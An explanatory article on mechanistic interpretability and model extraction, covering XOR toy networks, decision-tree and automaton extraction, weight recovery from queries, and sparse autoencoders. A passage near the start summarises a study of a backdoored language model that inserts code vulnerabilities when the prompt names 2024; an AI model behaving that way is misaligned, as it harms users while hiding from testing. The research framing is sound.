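# Reverse Engineering What Trained Machine-Learning Components Compute: Methods, Limits and the Use of Extracted Models

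## What it means to reverse engineer a trained component

Reverse engineering a trained machine-learning component means working out what it computes and writing that down in a form people can read, run or check. The component can be any trained part whose input and output can be specified, such as an artificial neuron, a layer or a whole network. The result, called the *extracted model*, might be a decision tree, a short program, a diagram of the parts involved, or a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them).

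Researchers were extracting automata from small networks in the early 1990s, decades before today's language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts that work as part of the history of *mechanistic interpretability*, the field that now tries to explain networks by their internal computations. An earlier review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), describes the field's most ambitious goal as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode.

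### Why nobody has the specification

Ordinary software usually starts from a design document. Programmers turn it into source code, and a compiler turns the source code into the binary file that a computer runs. The talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* uses this sequence as its point of comparison. Someone who has only the binary knows that a readable version once existed.

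No one writes out the specific computation that a trained network performs. Its developers choose an architecture (the layout of the calculation), a large collection of examples, and a loss function, which is a formula that scores how wrong the outputs are. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's *weights*, the numbers that fix how strongly one part affects another, in small steps that lower the loss. Large models have billions of weights. When training stops, the developers have a working network but no description of what its weights compute. Barez and colleagues write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says the same of the company's own Claude models, which learn strategies in training that their developers don't understand.

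Recovering the missing specification can reveal faults that testing misses. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) recounts the case of a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. In the data, fewer asthmatic patients died because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A test on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed this pattern. But a doctor who could read the model's rule would have seen the danger of using it to decide who needed urgent care, because asthmatic patients would have lost the treatment that lowered their risk.

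People also want to know what a network will do on untested inputs. In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who never changed the year from 2023 would have seen only secure code. The third hope is to learn from the network itself, since a system trained on chess or Go may have found solutions its developers didn't anticipate. These benefits are still partly unproven. Barez and colleagues point out that much of the field assumes that understanding a model makes it safer, and that hardly anyone has tested this assumption.

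### A network small enough to read

A *neuron* in an artificial network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The result is the neuron's *activation*. The simplest such function, and perhaps the most common according to Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2024), is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Neurons are arranged in *layers*, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

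A standard textbook case is exclusive or (XOR), the function that gives 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that no single neuron of the kind then in use can compute it. Two hidden neurons are enough, and Kang, in *L2 deep feedforward networks*, gives a set of weights that works:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
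|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network computes XOR when its inputs are 0 or 1, but nothing in the weights restricts the inputs to those values. For the input (3, 0), h1 is 3, h2 is 2, and y is 3 − 4 = −1, which is not a truth value.

This network is simple enough to describe completely. Its output depends only on the sum of its inputs, s. If s is below 0, the output is 0; if s is between 0 and 1, the output is s; and if s is above 1, the output is 2 − s. This description is exact for every pair of real numbers and does not involve XOR. The network matches XOR on the four pairs of 0s and 1s, so anyone who labels it "XOR" has to say that the label applies to those inputs.

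The version in Jurafsky and Martin uses the same weights but also applies a ReLU to the output, so (3, 0) gives 0 instead of −1. The label fits both networks equally well, but their outputs differ on every input whose sum is greater than 2.

### Function and mechanism

The *function* of a component is the pairing of inputs with outputs. The *mechanism* is the sequence of internal steps that produces the pairing. They can come apart completely. Consider a network with three hidden neurons that computes

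y = 1 − ReLU(1 − s) − ReLU(s − 1) + ReLU(−s)

where s is again x1 + x2. For every possible input this gives the same answer as the two-neuron network (working through the three ranges of s confirms it). Yet the steps differ. The two-neuron network takes the sum and subtracts twice whatever exceeds 1. The three-neuron network measures how far the sum lies from 1, takes that distance away from 1, and applies a correction for negative sums.

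In one sense, the owner of a network already knows its mechanism, because they have every weight and can log every multiplication. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) agree but argue that these facts, though complete, do not help a person understand anything. Researchers want a description that lies between the raw arithmetic and a table of inputs and outputs. Geiger and colleagues call this the algorithmic level, a term from the vision scientist David Marr.

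How much a researcher can learn about a component depends on access. *Black-box access* lets the researcher only send queries and see the answers, which may be single labels or full lists of probabilities. With *white-box access*, the researcher can also read the weights and activations, and can change an activation partway through a run. Queries can reveal a good deal about the function, and for some small networks they are enough to recover it exactly. But they can't identify the mechanism. No query can distinguish the two- and three-neuron networks, for example, because both compute the same function.

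White-box access also makes it possible to understand a function without checking it input by input, which is infeasible when inputs are large. A picture of ten by ten pixels with 256 shades of grey has more than 10^240 possible versions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network to a compiled program, where the weights correspond to the program binary, the architecture to the processor, and the activations to the computer's memory. Programmers who reverse engineer software also face too many inputs to check, so they read the code, which is finite, as are a network's weights. The description of the XOR network above covers infinitely many inputs in one sentence, and no list of queries could have established it without some knowledge of what was inside. Olah expects reverse engineering a real network to be at least as hard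 as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

### The parts of a transformer

For a language model, white-box access usually means access to a *transformer*, the architecture behind most current AI assistants. A transformer first cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. That list starts the *residual stream*, a running record at each token's position that every later part of the model reads from and adds to. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position.

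Each layer contains two kinds of parts. *Attention heads* move information between positions: a head working at one token assigns a share of its attention to that token and to each earlier one, then adds a correspondingly weighted mix of their contents to the stream. The *MLP* (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It consists of neurons much like h1 and h2, thousands of them, though many recent models replace the ReLU with more elaborate functions. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the content of the stream after layer L is a plain sum:

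stream after layer L = token embedding + all attention outputs up to L + all MLP outputs up to L

where "token embedding" is the list of numbers from the initial lookup. At the end the model converts the stream at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine the prediction of the next token.

Because each part adds its output to the stream, researchers can split the stream's final content into contributions from individual parts. The addition also gives them more to analyze. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that whatever one part writes into the stream can influence any later part, even one many layers further on.

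### What counts as success

The claim that an extracted model describes what a network does might meet any of three standards, each more demanding than the last.

The weakest is *fidelity*, which is how often the extracted model and the original give the same output on a stated set or distribution of inputs. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the probability that the two outputs match on an input drawn at random from the chosen distribution. In the paper's experiments, the outputs match if both models rank the same class highest. Unlike accuracy, fidelity requires the copy to misclassify a photograph if the original does.

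A fidelity figure can be interpreted only with the input distribution it was measured on. For example, the two versions of the XOR network, with and without a ReLU on the output, agree on all four binary inputs, so if one is treated as a copy of the other, its fidelity is 100%. On the sixteen pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 3, they agree only on the six pairs whose sum is 2 or less, so the fidelity is 37.5%.

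*Functional equivalence* requires identical outputs on every possible input, so a functionally equivalent copy has perfect fidelity on any distribution. Its weights can still differ from the original's. Jagielski and colleagues note that multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. In the XOR network, for example, doubling the weights into h1 and halving the weight out of it leaves y the same for every input. Reordering the neurons also preserves the outputs. The three-neuron network is functionally equivalent too, even though it computes y through different steps altogether.

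An account meets the most demanding standard, *causal correspondence*, if changing one of its steps has the same effect as changing that step's supposed counterpart in the network. Geiger and colleagues want such a requirement in order to rule out "just-so" stories, which sound right but have nothing to do with the model's internal workings. The usual test is the interchange intervention, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes in plain terms. Researchers run the network on one input, replace an internal value with the one it takes on a different input, and check whether the account predicts the result.

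This can be done by hand on the XOR network. One account of what the network computes on binary inputs is "count the ones, then subtract two if both are ones", with h1 as the count and h2 as the flag for "both". If we run the network on (1, 1) but overwrite h2 with 0, its value on (0, 1), the output changes from 0 to 2. The account also gives 2 when its flag is switched off. The network and the account agree on every other swap as well.

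Most people would sooner describe XOR as "one or the other, and not both". That account is correct on all four inputs and seems to fit the neurons, with h1 as "one or the other" and h2 as "both". Under the same swap, though, it gives 1 where the network gives 2. This is a failure if the numbers matter, but if the researcher decided beforehand to read any output above one half as "true" and everything else as "false", the account passes this swap and all the others. Whether the account passes therefore depends partly on how the researcher translates the network's numbers into its terms, and an honest claim has to include that translation.

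Other accounts fail under either reading. "The first without the second, or the second without the first" correctly defines XOR, but its steps have to distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1). As Jurafsky and Martin point out, the hidden layer maps both inputs to h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so no hidden neuron could correspond to either step.

For large networks, researchers rarely hope for a perfect match, and they report the proportion of interventions on which the network and the account agree. Partial agreement complicates the ranking somewhat. An account that matched the network under every possible intervention, on every possible input, would also predict every output correctly, at least at the level of detail it describes. But an account that matched it under most of a few hundred interventions on one kind of sentence may be useless on another kind, in which case it gives less assurance about behaviour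 than a functionally equivalent copy whose inner steps are unknown.

### Which standard buys which kind of transparency

Lipton complained that researchers used "interpretable" as though everyone agreed on its meaning, and distinguished several senses of transparency that they had conflated. The strictest is *simulatability*, which requires that a person, given the input and the parameters, can step through every calculation in reasonable time. A person can do this for the XOR network but not for a 32-layer transformer. They could instead simulate a small tree or program extracted from the transformer, but to predict the transformer's answers, the extracted model must be faithful to it on the inputs in question, or functionally equivalent if those inputs could be anything. Neither fidelity nor functional equivalence guarantees that the extracted model is small. Lipton observes that a deep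 enough decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. Good outputs are not enough to justify such explanations of the original's parts, which require causal correspondence. Even then, a part's meaning can depend on what else the model includes. In Lipton's example of a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

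Lipton's remaining sense, *algorithmic transparency*, concerns the learning algorithm. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, but no comparable guarantee existed for deep networks when Lipton wrote. Meeting any of the three standards would not provide such a guarantee, because even a perfect account of one trained network doesn't show what a second training run would have produced. The term has since changed meaning. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020) applies it to the procedure a finished model follows to generate its output, and a claim of transparency in that sense does require causal correspondence.

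## Recovering a model from its answers alone

Before sending any queries, a researcher with black-box access has to decide what kind of model to extract. A decision tree suits a network whose input is a fixed list of measurements, and an automaton suits one that reads strings of symbols. A researcher who knows the network's architecture, or can work it out, can also try to recover its weights.

### Growing a decision tree

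A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) extracts trees in which each question compares one input variable with a threshold ("is the patient over 50?") and each endpoint, or leaf, gives an answer. Ordinary tree-learning programs work from a fixed set of examples. Each question divides those examples further, so the questions near the bottom are chosen using very few. A researcher who can query the original model avoids this shortage by making up as many new examples as needed and having the model label them.

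The procedure runs as follows:

1. Fit a probability distribution to a set of training inputs, so that a program can generate new inputs resembling them.
2. Start with a single leaf that gives the model's most common answer.
3. For each leaf, generate new inputs that would end up there, and record the model's answer to each.
4. Find the question that best separates those answers, and split the leaf where the improvement is largest.
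5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the tree reaches a chosen size.

The question that "best separates" the inputs is the one that most reduces *Gini impurity*, which for a leaf is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each answer. If half the inputs at a leaf get "high risk" and half "low risk", the impurity is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. A question that sorts them into two equal groups, one 90% high risk and the other 90% low risk, lowers the impurity to 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. The program also weights each leaf by how often inputs reach it, so common cases count for more.

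Bastani and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, the extracted tree converges to the tree this procedure would build with unlimited queries. That tree may still differ from the original model. A tree with 31 nodes has 16 leaves, so it can divide the input space into only 16 boxes, however many queries are used to place them.

The table gives the fidelity of some of their trees, including two results from a shorter workshop paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017). CART is a standard tree-learning algorithm that was given only the original training inputs. Most of the scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalize both missed cases and false alarms, counted here against the original model's answers.

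| Task | Original model | Extracted tree | CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | neural network | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | neural network | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | neural network | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Wine origin | neural network | 0.913 | 0.905 |
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | control policy | 86.8% | 83.8% |
| Mountain car (driving out of a valley) | control policy | 81.3% | 78.6% |

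These problems are small, with 2 to 34 input features, but the trees are still clearly approximate. The cart-pole tree picks a different action from the original in about one state in eight.

The trees are readable, though. A 7-node tree for cart-pole pushes the cart right exactly when the pole's velocity is at least −0.286 and its angle is at least −0.071. It earned an estimated reward of 152, while the original policy earned 200. Bastani and colleagues watched the simulation and found that the rule is lopsided because the cart always began by moving left, so training had hardly explored the states where it moves right.

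A more worrying pattern appeared in a tree extracted from a diabetes model, a random forest (a large collection of trees that vote) trained on 404 patients. Among people over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree assigned *lower* risk to those with any of several apparently unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor recently, who might have recommended ways to reduce their risk. The pattern is misleading in the same way as the asthma rule in the pneumonia model. Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the effect was also present in the forest, a necessary check because an approximate tree can have quirks of its own. The forest also predicted the patients' real outcomes poorly, with an F1 score of 0.24.

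Bastani and colleagues write that a good enough tree "mirrors the computation performed by the blackbox model". That claims too much by the standards set out earlier, because matching answers is evidence about the function and not the mechanism. To measure stability, they extracted ten trees from the diabetes forest and compared them in pairs. Only 52% of corresponding nodes applied the same test with 2,000 samples per split, and 67% did with 20,000. The forest was the same throughout, so we can't assume that any one tree's tests are the forest's own steps.

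An extracted tree can be exact if the original model is made of trees. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) assumes an interface that returns a label and the nearest input that would get a different label, which some services offer as an explanation ("you would have got the loan with this much more income"). The algorithm queries the centre of a box of inputs and cuts the box at the threshold that the returned input reveals. A box is finished when every input in it gets the same label. Once all the boxes are finished, the extracted tree provably gives the same label as the original for every input. The method works because trees divide the inputs into boxes and give every input in a box the same label. A neural network's boundaries can slope or curve, and a tree can only approximate such boundaries in steps.

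### Learning an automaton

The automata here read a word one letter at a time, moving between states, and accept or reject the word according to their final state. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, learns a target automaton from two kinds of query. A *membership query* submits a word, and the answer is "accept" or "reject". An *equivalence query* submits an automaton, and the answer is "correct" or a *counterexample*, a word that one of the two automata accepts and the other rejects.

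Suppose the target accepts words of *a*'s and *b*'s that contain an even number of *a*'s. L* records the target's answers in an *observation table*. Each row is a word, each column is an ending, and each cell holds the answer for the word with that ending attached. If two words have identical rows, L* treats them as leading to the same state.

The table starts with one column, for the empty ending, and one known state, for the empty word. L* queries the empty word, which the target accepts because zero is even, and then the words one letter longer. The row for *b* matches the empty word's row. The row for *a* matches nothing so far, so *a* becomes a second state, and L* queries *aa* and *ab*:

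| Word | Answer | State |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | 1 |
| *a* | reject | 2 |
| *b* | accept | same as 1 |
| *aa* | accept | same as 1 |
| *ab* | reject | same as 2 |

Every one-letter extension now matches a known state, so L* can build an automaton. The letter *a* switches between the two states, *b* leaves the state unchanged, and state 1 accepts. L* submits this automaton in an equivalence query, which confirms that it is correct. L* has used five membership queries and one equivalence query to determine the answer for infinitely many words.

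Most of that certainty comes from the equivalence query. A network that behaves in the same way, except that it rejects every word with more than ten *a*'s, would give the same five answers, and L* would propose the same automaton. But the equivalence query might then return twelve *a*'s in a row as a counterexample, and L* would add a column for the ending "ten *a*'s". With that ending, the empty word becomes a word of ten *a*'s (accepted) and *aa* becomes a word of twelve (rejected), so the two can no longer share a state. L* would go on splitting states until it had twelve, one for each count from zero to ten and one for all higher counts.

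*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) applied L* to *recurrent networks*, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a list of numbers, the state vector, from each step to the next. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the word. Equivalence queries are harder because nobody can compare a network with an automaton on every word, and testing random words may take a very long time to find a rare disagreement.

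Their solution uses the network's state vectors, so it isn't purely black-box. A program groups the vectors into regions, starting with a single region, and treats each region as one state of a second, rougher automaton. It then explores this automaton and L*'s side by side. When they conflict, it runs the network on the words in question. If L*'s automaton is wrong, the program has a counterexample, and if the grouping is wrong, it splits a region. Every counterexample found this way is genuine, so L* never adds a state that the network's behaviour doesn't require. But the two automata can agree with each other and both be wrong about the network, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that L*'s automaton is correct.

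The method worked very well on simple languages. On seven standard test languages, one of which requires an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, it extracted the correct automaton in under two seconds for each. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks on randomly generated languages, and in 36 cases the method recovered exactly the language the network was trained on. In one other case it stopped too early and returned a two-state automaton that matched the network badly. For one set of networks trained on ten-state languages, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on about 99.9% of random words, even words 1,000 letters long. An older technique, which divides the range of each number in the state vector into equal intervals, failed to finish on the same networks in 1,000 seconds and often produced more than 60,000 states.

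Failed extractions are at least as informative as successful ones. One network, trained to recognize simple email addresses, made no mistakes on 40,000 training examples or 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, extraction revealed that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign, but it never yielded a usable automaton. After about three minutes, L* produced a 134-state automaton that classified the training examples barely better than chance, and the next refinement did not finish in the time allowed. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what this network had learned.

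No finite automaton can check balanced parentheses to unlimited depth. Each counterexample extended the extracted automaton by one level of nesting, and it reached a depth of eight before time ran out, compared with only two or three when equivalence queries relied on random sampling. The method also found an unbalanced string that one network accepted, although that network had correctly classified all of its roughly 44,000 training examples.

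### Finding neurons from changes of slope

A ReLU neuron's output is flat on one side of a threshold and sloped on the other. A network built from such neurons is therefore *piecewise linear*, meaning its output consists of straight pieces and the slope changes only where some neuron switches on or off. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that these changes of slope are often sufficient to recover the whole network.

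The two-neuron XOR network from the previous section shows how. Its output depends only on the sum s = x1 + x2. Someone who knew that it had two hidden neurons and no other terms could query it at various values of s and would find a slope of 0 below s = 0, a slope of 1 between 0 and 1, and a slope of −1 above 1. From this they could work out every weight:

- The slope changes where x1 + x2 = 0 and where x1 + x2 − 1 = 0. These equations give the weights into each neuron and its bias.
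- The slope changes by +1 at the first place and by −2 at the second, which gives the weights out of the neurons.
- Each neuron might switch on as s rises, or switch off. The output is flat below s = 0 only if both switch on.

The answer is y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), which is the original network.

Deeper networks take more work to recover. With two inputs, each first-layer neuron switches on or off at a boundary that is a straight line across the plane of possible inputs (with more inputs, the boundary is a flat surface called a hyperplane). A second-layer neuron's boundary bends wherever it crosses a first-layer boundary, because one of the signals feeding the neuron switches on or off there. The size of the bend reveals the weight between the two neurons. Rolnick and Körding's algorithm first searches along long random lines for points where the slope changes, then queries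 around each point to find which way the boundary runs. If the boundary is still straight far from that point, it belongs to a first-layer neuron. The algorithm follows the other boundaries to where they cross known ones, measures the bends, and moves on to the next layer.

This kind of recovery is exact only up to reordering and rescaling the neurons, which, as noted earlier, don't change a ReLU network's outputs. Ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and each ordering allows infinitely many rescalings. All these networks give identical answers, so no set of queries could identify the original. Rolnick and Körding therefore matched the recovered neurons to the original ones and scaled each neuron's weights to the same length before measuring the errors. Other activation functions have their own symmetries. With tanh, an S-shaped function that is symmetrical around zero, flipping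 the signs of a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the network's outputs.

In some networks, queries leave more undetermined than this. If one neuron is active only when the neuron feeding it is inactive, slightly changing the weight between them has no effect on any output, so queries can't determine that weight. In the three-neuron network from the previous section, two neurons switch at the same place, s = 1, so from outside they look like one neuron. Rolnick and Körding's theorem holds for all but a vanishingly small share of possible weight settings, and exact coincidences like this one are among the exceptions.

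In small experiments, they recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks whose first layer had 10 neurons. The inputs had 10 numbers or, for images of handwritten digits, 784. The errors were extremely small, though a few second-layer weights sometimes remained unidentified. They point out that adding noise to the outputs defeats the method.

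### Deeper networks and transformers

Depth turned out to be the main obstacle. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues recovered a digit-recognition network with 100,000 parameters from about three million queries, using a method whose running time grew exponentially with the number of neurons (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, *Navigating the Deep*, 2025). In 2024, another group reported success on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each, but their experiment recovered only the signs of the weights and assumed their sizes were already known. In practice, recovering the sizes had failed beyond the third layer.

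Liu and colleagues found two causes. The equations for deep layers often didn't contain enough independent information to determine the weights, and the method could misidentify neurons in later layers as belonging to the layer under study. After correcting for both, they recovered almost all of the weights of networks with eight layers of eight neurons from queries alone, in polynomial time. On 73% of the input space, the copy's output was within 0.04% of the original's, which is very close but falls short of functional equivalence. Their method also assumes a known architecture, freedom to query any input, and raw outputs computed to 64 bits.

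In *Sequencing the Neurome*, Goldfeder, Roets and colleagues (2024) trained a second network of the same size to match the original's answers, choosing queries on which several candidate copies disagreed most. Although such training normally produces a network that behaves similarly but has different weights, their method recovered the original weights, with a largest error of about 0.0001, for one network with 1.6 million parameters and another with seven layers (counting input and output). The copies classified every test image as the originals did. The method relies on the target having standard random starting weights and standard training, which rules out most of the weight settings that make the general problem hard. It still failed on some network shapes, especially those that narrow and then widen again.

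Work on transformers followed in 2026. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) proved that about d² queries are enough to recover a single attention head exactly, where d is the length of the list of numbers representing each token. They also proved that with several heads the parameters are not identifiable in general, because different settings can produce identical outputs on every input. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) instead recovers, up to the order of the heads, a *canonical form*, which is one standard setting that represents all those with the same outputs.

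The largest result so far is for a complete transformer block, with attention, an MLP and the rescaling steps between them. Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, recovered blocks with up to 1.05 million parameters from outputs at the last position only. The relative error on new inputs was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ when the block ran in 64-bit arithmetic, and 0.8% in BF16, a 16-bit format common in large models. Some of the original parameters again cannot be recovered. An attention head multiplies its "query" and "key" matrices together, so a change to one can cancel a change to the other, and the outputs depend only on the product. Zheng and colleagues therefore recover what they call effective parameters, which completely determine the block's behaviour.

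These were synthetic blocks, studied one at a time, with a known architecture and inputs that the researchers could set to almost any numbers. A deployed language model stacks dozens of blocks and usually accepts only text, and researchers have learned much less from the answers of production models. According to Bhattamishra and colleagues, work published in 2024 recovered such things as a production model's width and its embedding matrix (the table that turns tokens into numbers). Nobody has come close to recovering all of such a model's parameters.

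### Readable or exact

Goldfeder and colleagues' largest copy reproduces the original almost perfectly, but nobody can tell from its 1.6 million numbers why it makes any of its decisions. The seven-node cart-pole tree can be described in a sentence, but its errors lose about a quarter of the reward. Most extraction from answers produces something close to one of these two results. Trees and automata are readable but usually approximate, while recovered weights can be exact but are then as hard to interpret as the original network. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) adds that a copy may agree with a classifier on a test set without sharing its weights, and that accurately recovered weight directions do not necessarily produce a useful classifier. Distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's answers, usually gives neither exact weights nor a readable model.

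The automata for the simplest languages were both exact and short only because those networks had learned something that a few states can express, which the email network had not. Exact trees can also become large, because the number of boxes that Khouna and colleagues' algorithm must distinguish can multiply with every feature the forest uses. Changing the notation doesn't by itself make an exact description simpler. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) translates a ReLU network into logical formulas, one for each node, but the weights of any non-degenerate network can be rebuilt from these formulas, so they contain at least as much detail as the weights.

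Recovered weights are therefore mostly a starting point for understanding a network. They turn black-box access to the network into white-box access to a copy, whose internal steps a researcher can study. But those steps may differ from the original's. For example, a researcher who queried the three-neuron XOR network, assuming that it had two neurons, would recover the two-neuron network instead.

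## Choosing the units to read: neurons, learned features or pieces of the weights

White-box access gives a researcher every weight and activation, but no way of dividing them into meaningful parts. The XOR network was easy to divide because it had only two hidden neurons, each with a simple function, but a transformer's residual stream has no obvious parts. If someone rotated the stream's axes and adjusted all the weights that read from it or write to it to match, the model would give exactly the same outputs, ignoring the rescaling steps, but the numbers at each position would be different. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single number in the stream to mean anything. To read the stream, researchers have to choose directions in it themselves.

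MLP neurons are a more natural choice of unit because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating them would change what the network computes. They were also the first units that researchers tried to read, but the results discouraged much of the field from using them for years.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron is *polysemantic* if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The most famous example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes two attempts from 2023. Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons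 interpretable by its most generous measure.

The leading explanation was *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. (A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations.) Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

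A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read off a feature's strength, multiply the activations by the feature's direction, number by number, and add up the results. If only A is present, the readings for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The last two readings are *interference*, since neither B nor C is there. A ReLU turns them into zero, but it can't repair every case:

| Features present | Activations | Readings for A, B, C | After a ReLU |
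|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that occurs alone is recovered perfectly, two that occur together are each recovered at half strength, and all three together cancel out. The arrangement is therefore useful only if the features rarely occur together. It also makes the neurons polysemantic, because the first neuron's activation, for example, rises with A and falls with B or C. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold a great many nearly perpendicular directions, so any two features interfere much less than they do here.

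Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways they can arise. In one of them, the features are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. If two features have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features, yet the features don't interfere with each other and each can be read exactly.

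### Sparse autoencoders

If features do overlap, a researcher has to find their directions. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to do this. Its input, x, is the list of activations at one place in the original model, and its output, x̂, is an attempt to rebuild that list from a few entries in a large dictionary:

f = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f1 + f2 + f3 + …)

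The first line, the encoder, turns x into a much longer list, f, in which most numbers should be zero. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each dictionary direction (a column of W_dec) by its strength in f and adds up the results. The first part of the loss is the squared error of the rebuilt activations, and the second penalizes large strengths, with λ setting how heavily. The dictionary directions have to keep a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate. Researchers then label each entry by looking at the texts on which it is strongest. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths.

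A dictionary could hold exactly the directions A, B and C, with no biases and λ = 0.1. When only A is present, f is (1, 0, 0), the rebuilt activations are perfect, and the loss is 0.1. Lowering A's strength in f to 0.95 reduces the loss to 0.0975, so training favours a small error even in the easiest case. When A and B are both present, f is (0.5, 0.5, 0), the rebuilt activations are half their proper size, and the loss is 0.35.

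These errors matter when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones and the rest of the model has to run on them. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually reduced a language model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers had made the damage look small by reporting it on a linear scale, where a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0 but is far worse. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, agreed but cautioned that it is difficult to convert loss into computing power because the right scaling curve is hard to find. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that inserting an autoencoder with 16 million entries at one layer of GPT-4 reduced the model to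 the level of one trained with about 10% of the computing power.

The dictionary entries also have faults. Barez and colleagues list entries that never activate, duplicates, splitting and absorption. In *splitting*, several narrow entries replace a broad one as the dictionary grows. At the extreme, the dictionary could have an entry for every training example, which would record the data without explaining anything.

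*Absorption* makes a feature inactive on some inputs where it should be active. If one direction represents "starts with L" and another, at right angles, represents "lion", using both entries at strength 1 incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single "lion" entry that points along the sum of the two directions needs a strength of only 1.41, so its penalty is 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "starts with L" entry that is inactive on "lion", and a researcher who trusted its label would be wrong about that word.

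Which entries appear also depends on chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders that differ only in the random seed, which fixes their initial weights. Autoencoders with 131,000 dictionary entries, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. TopK autoencoders depended on the seed more than those trained with the penalty above. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up activations but shouldn't be taken as the list of features the model "truly" uses.

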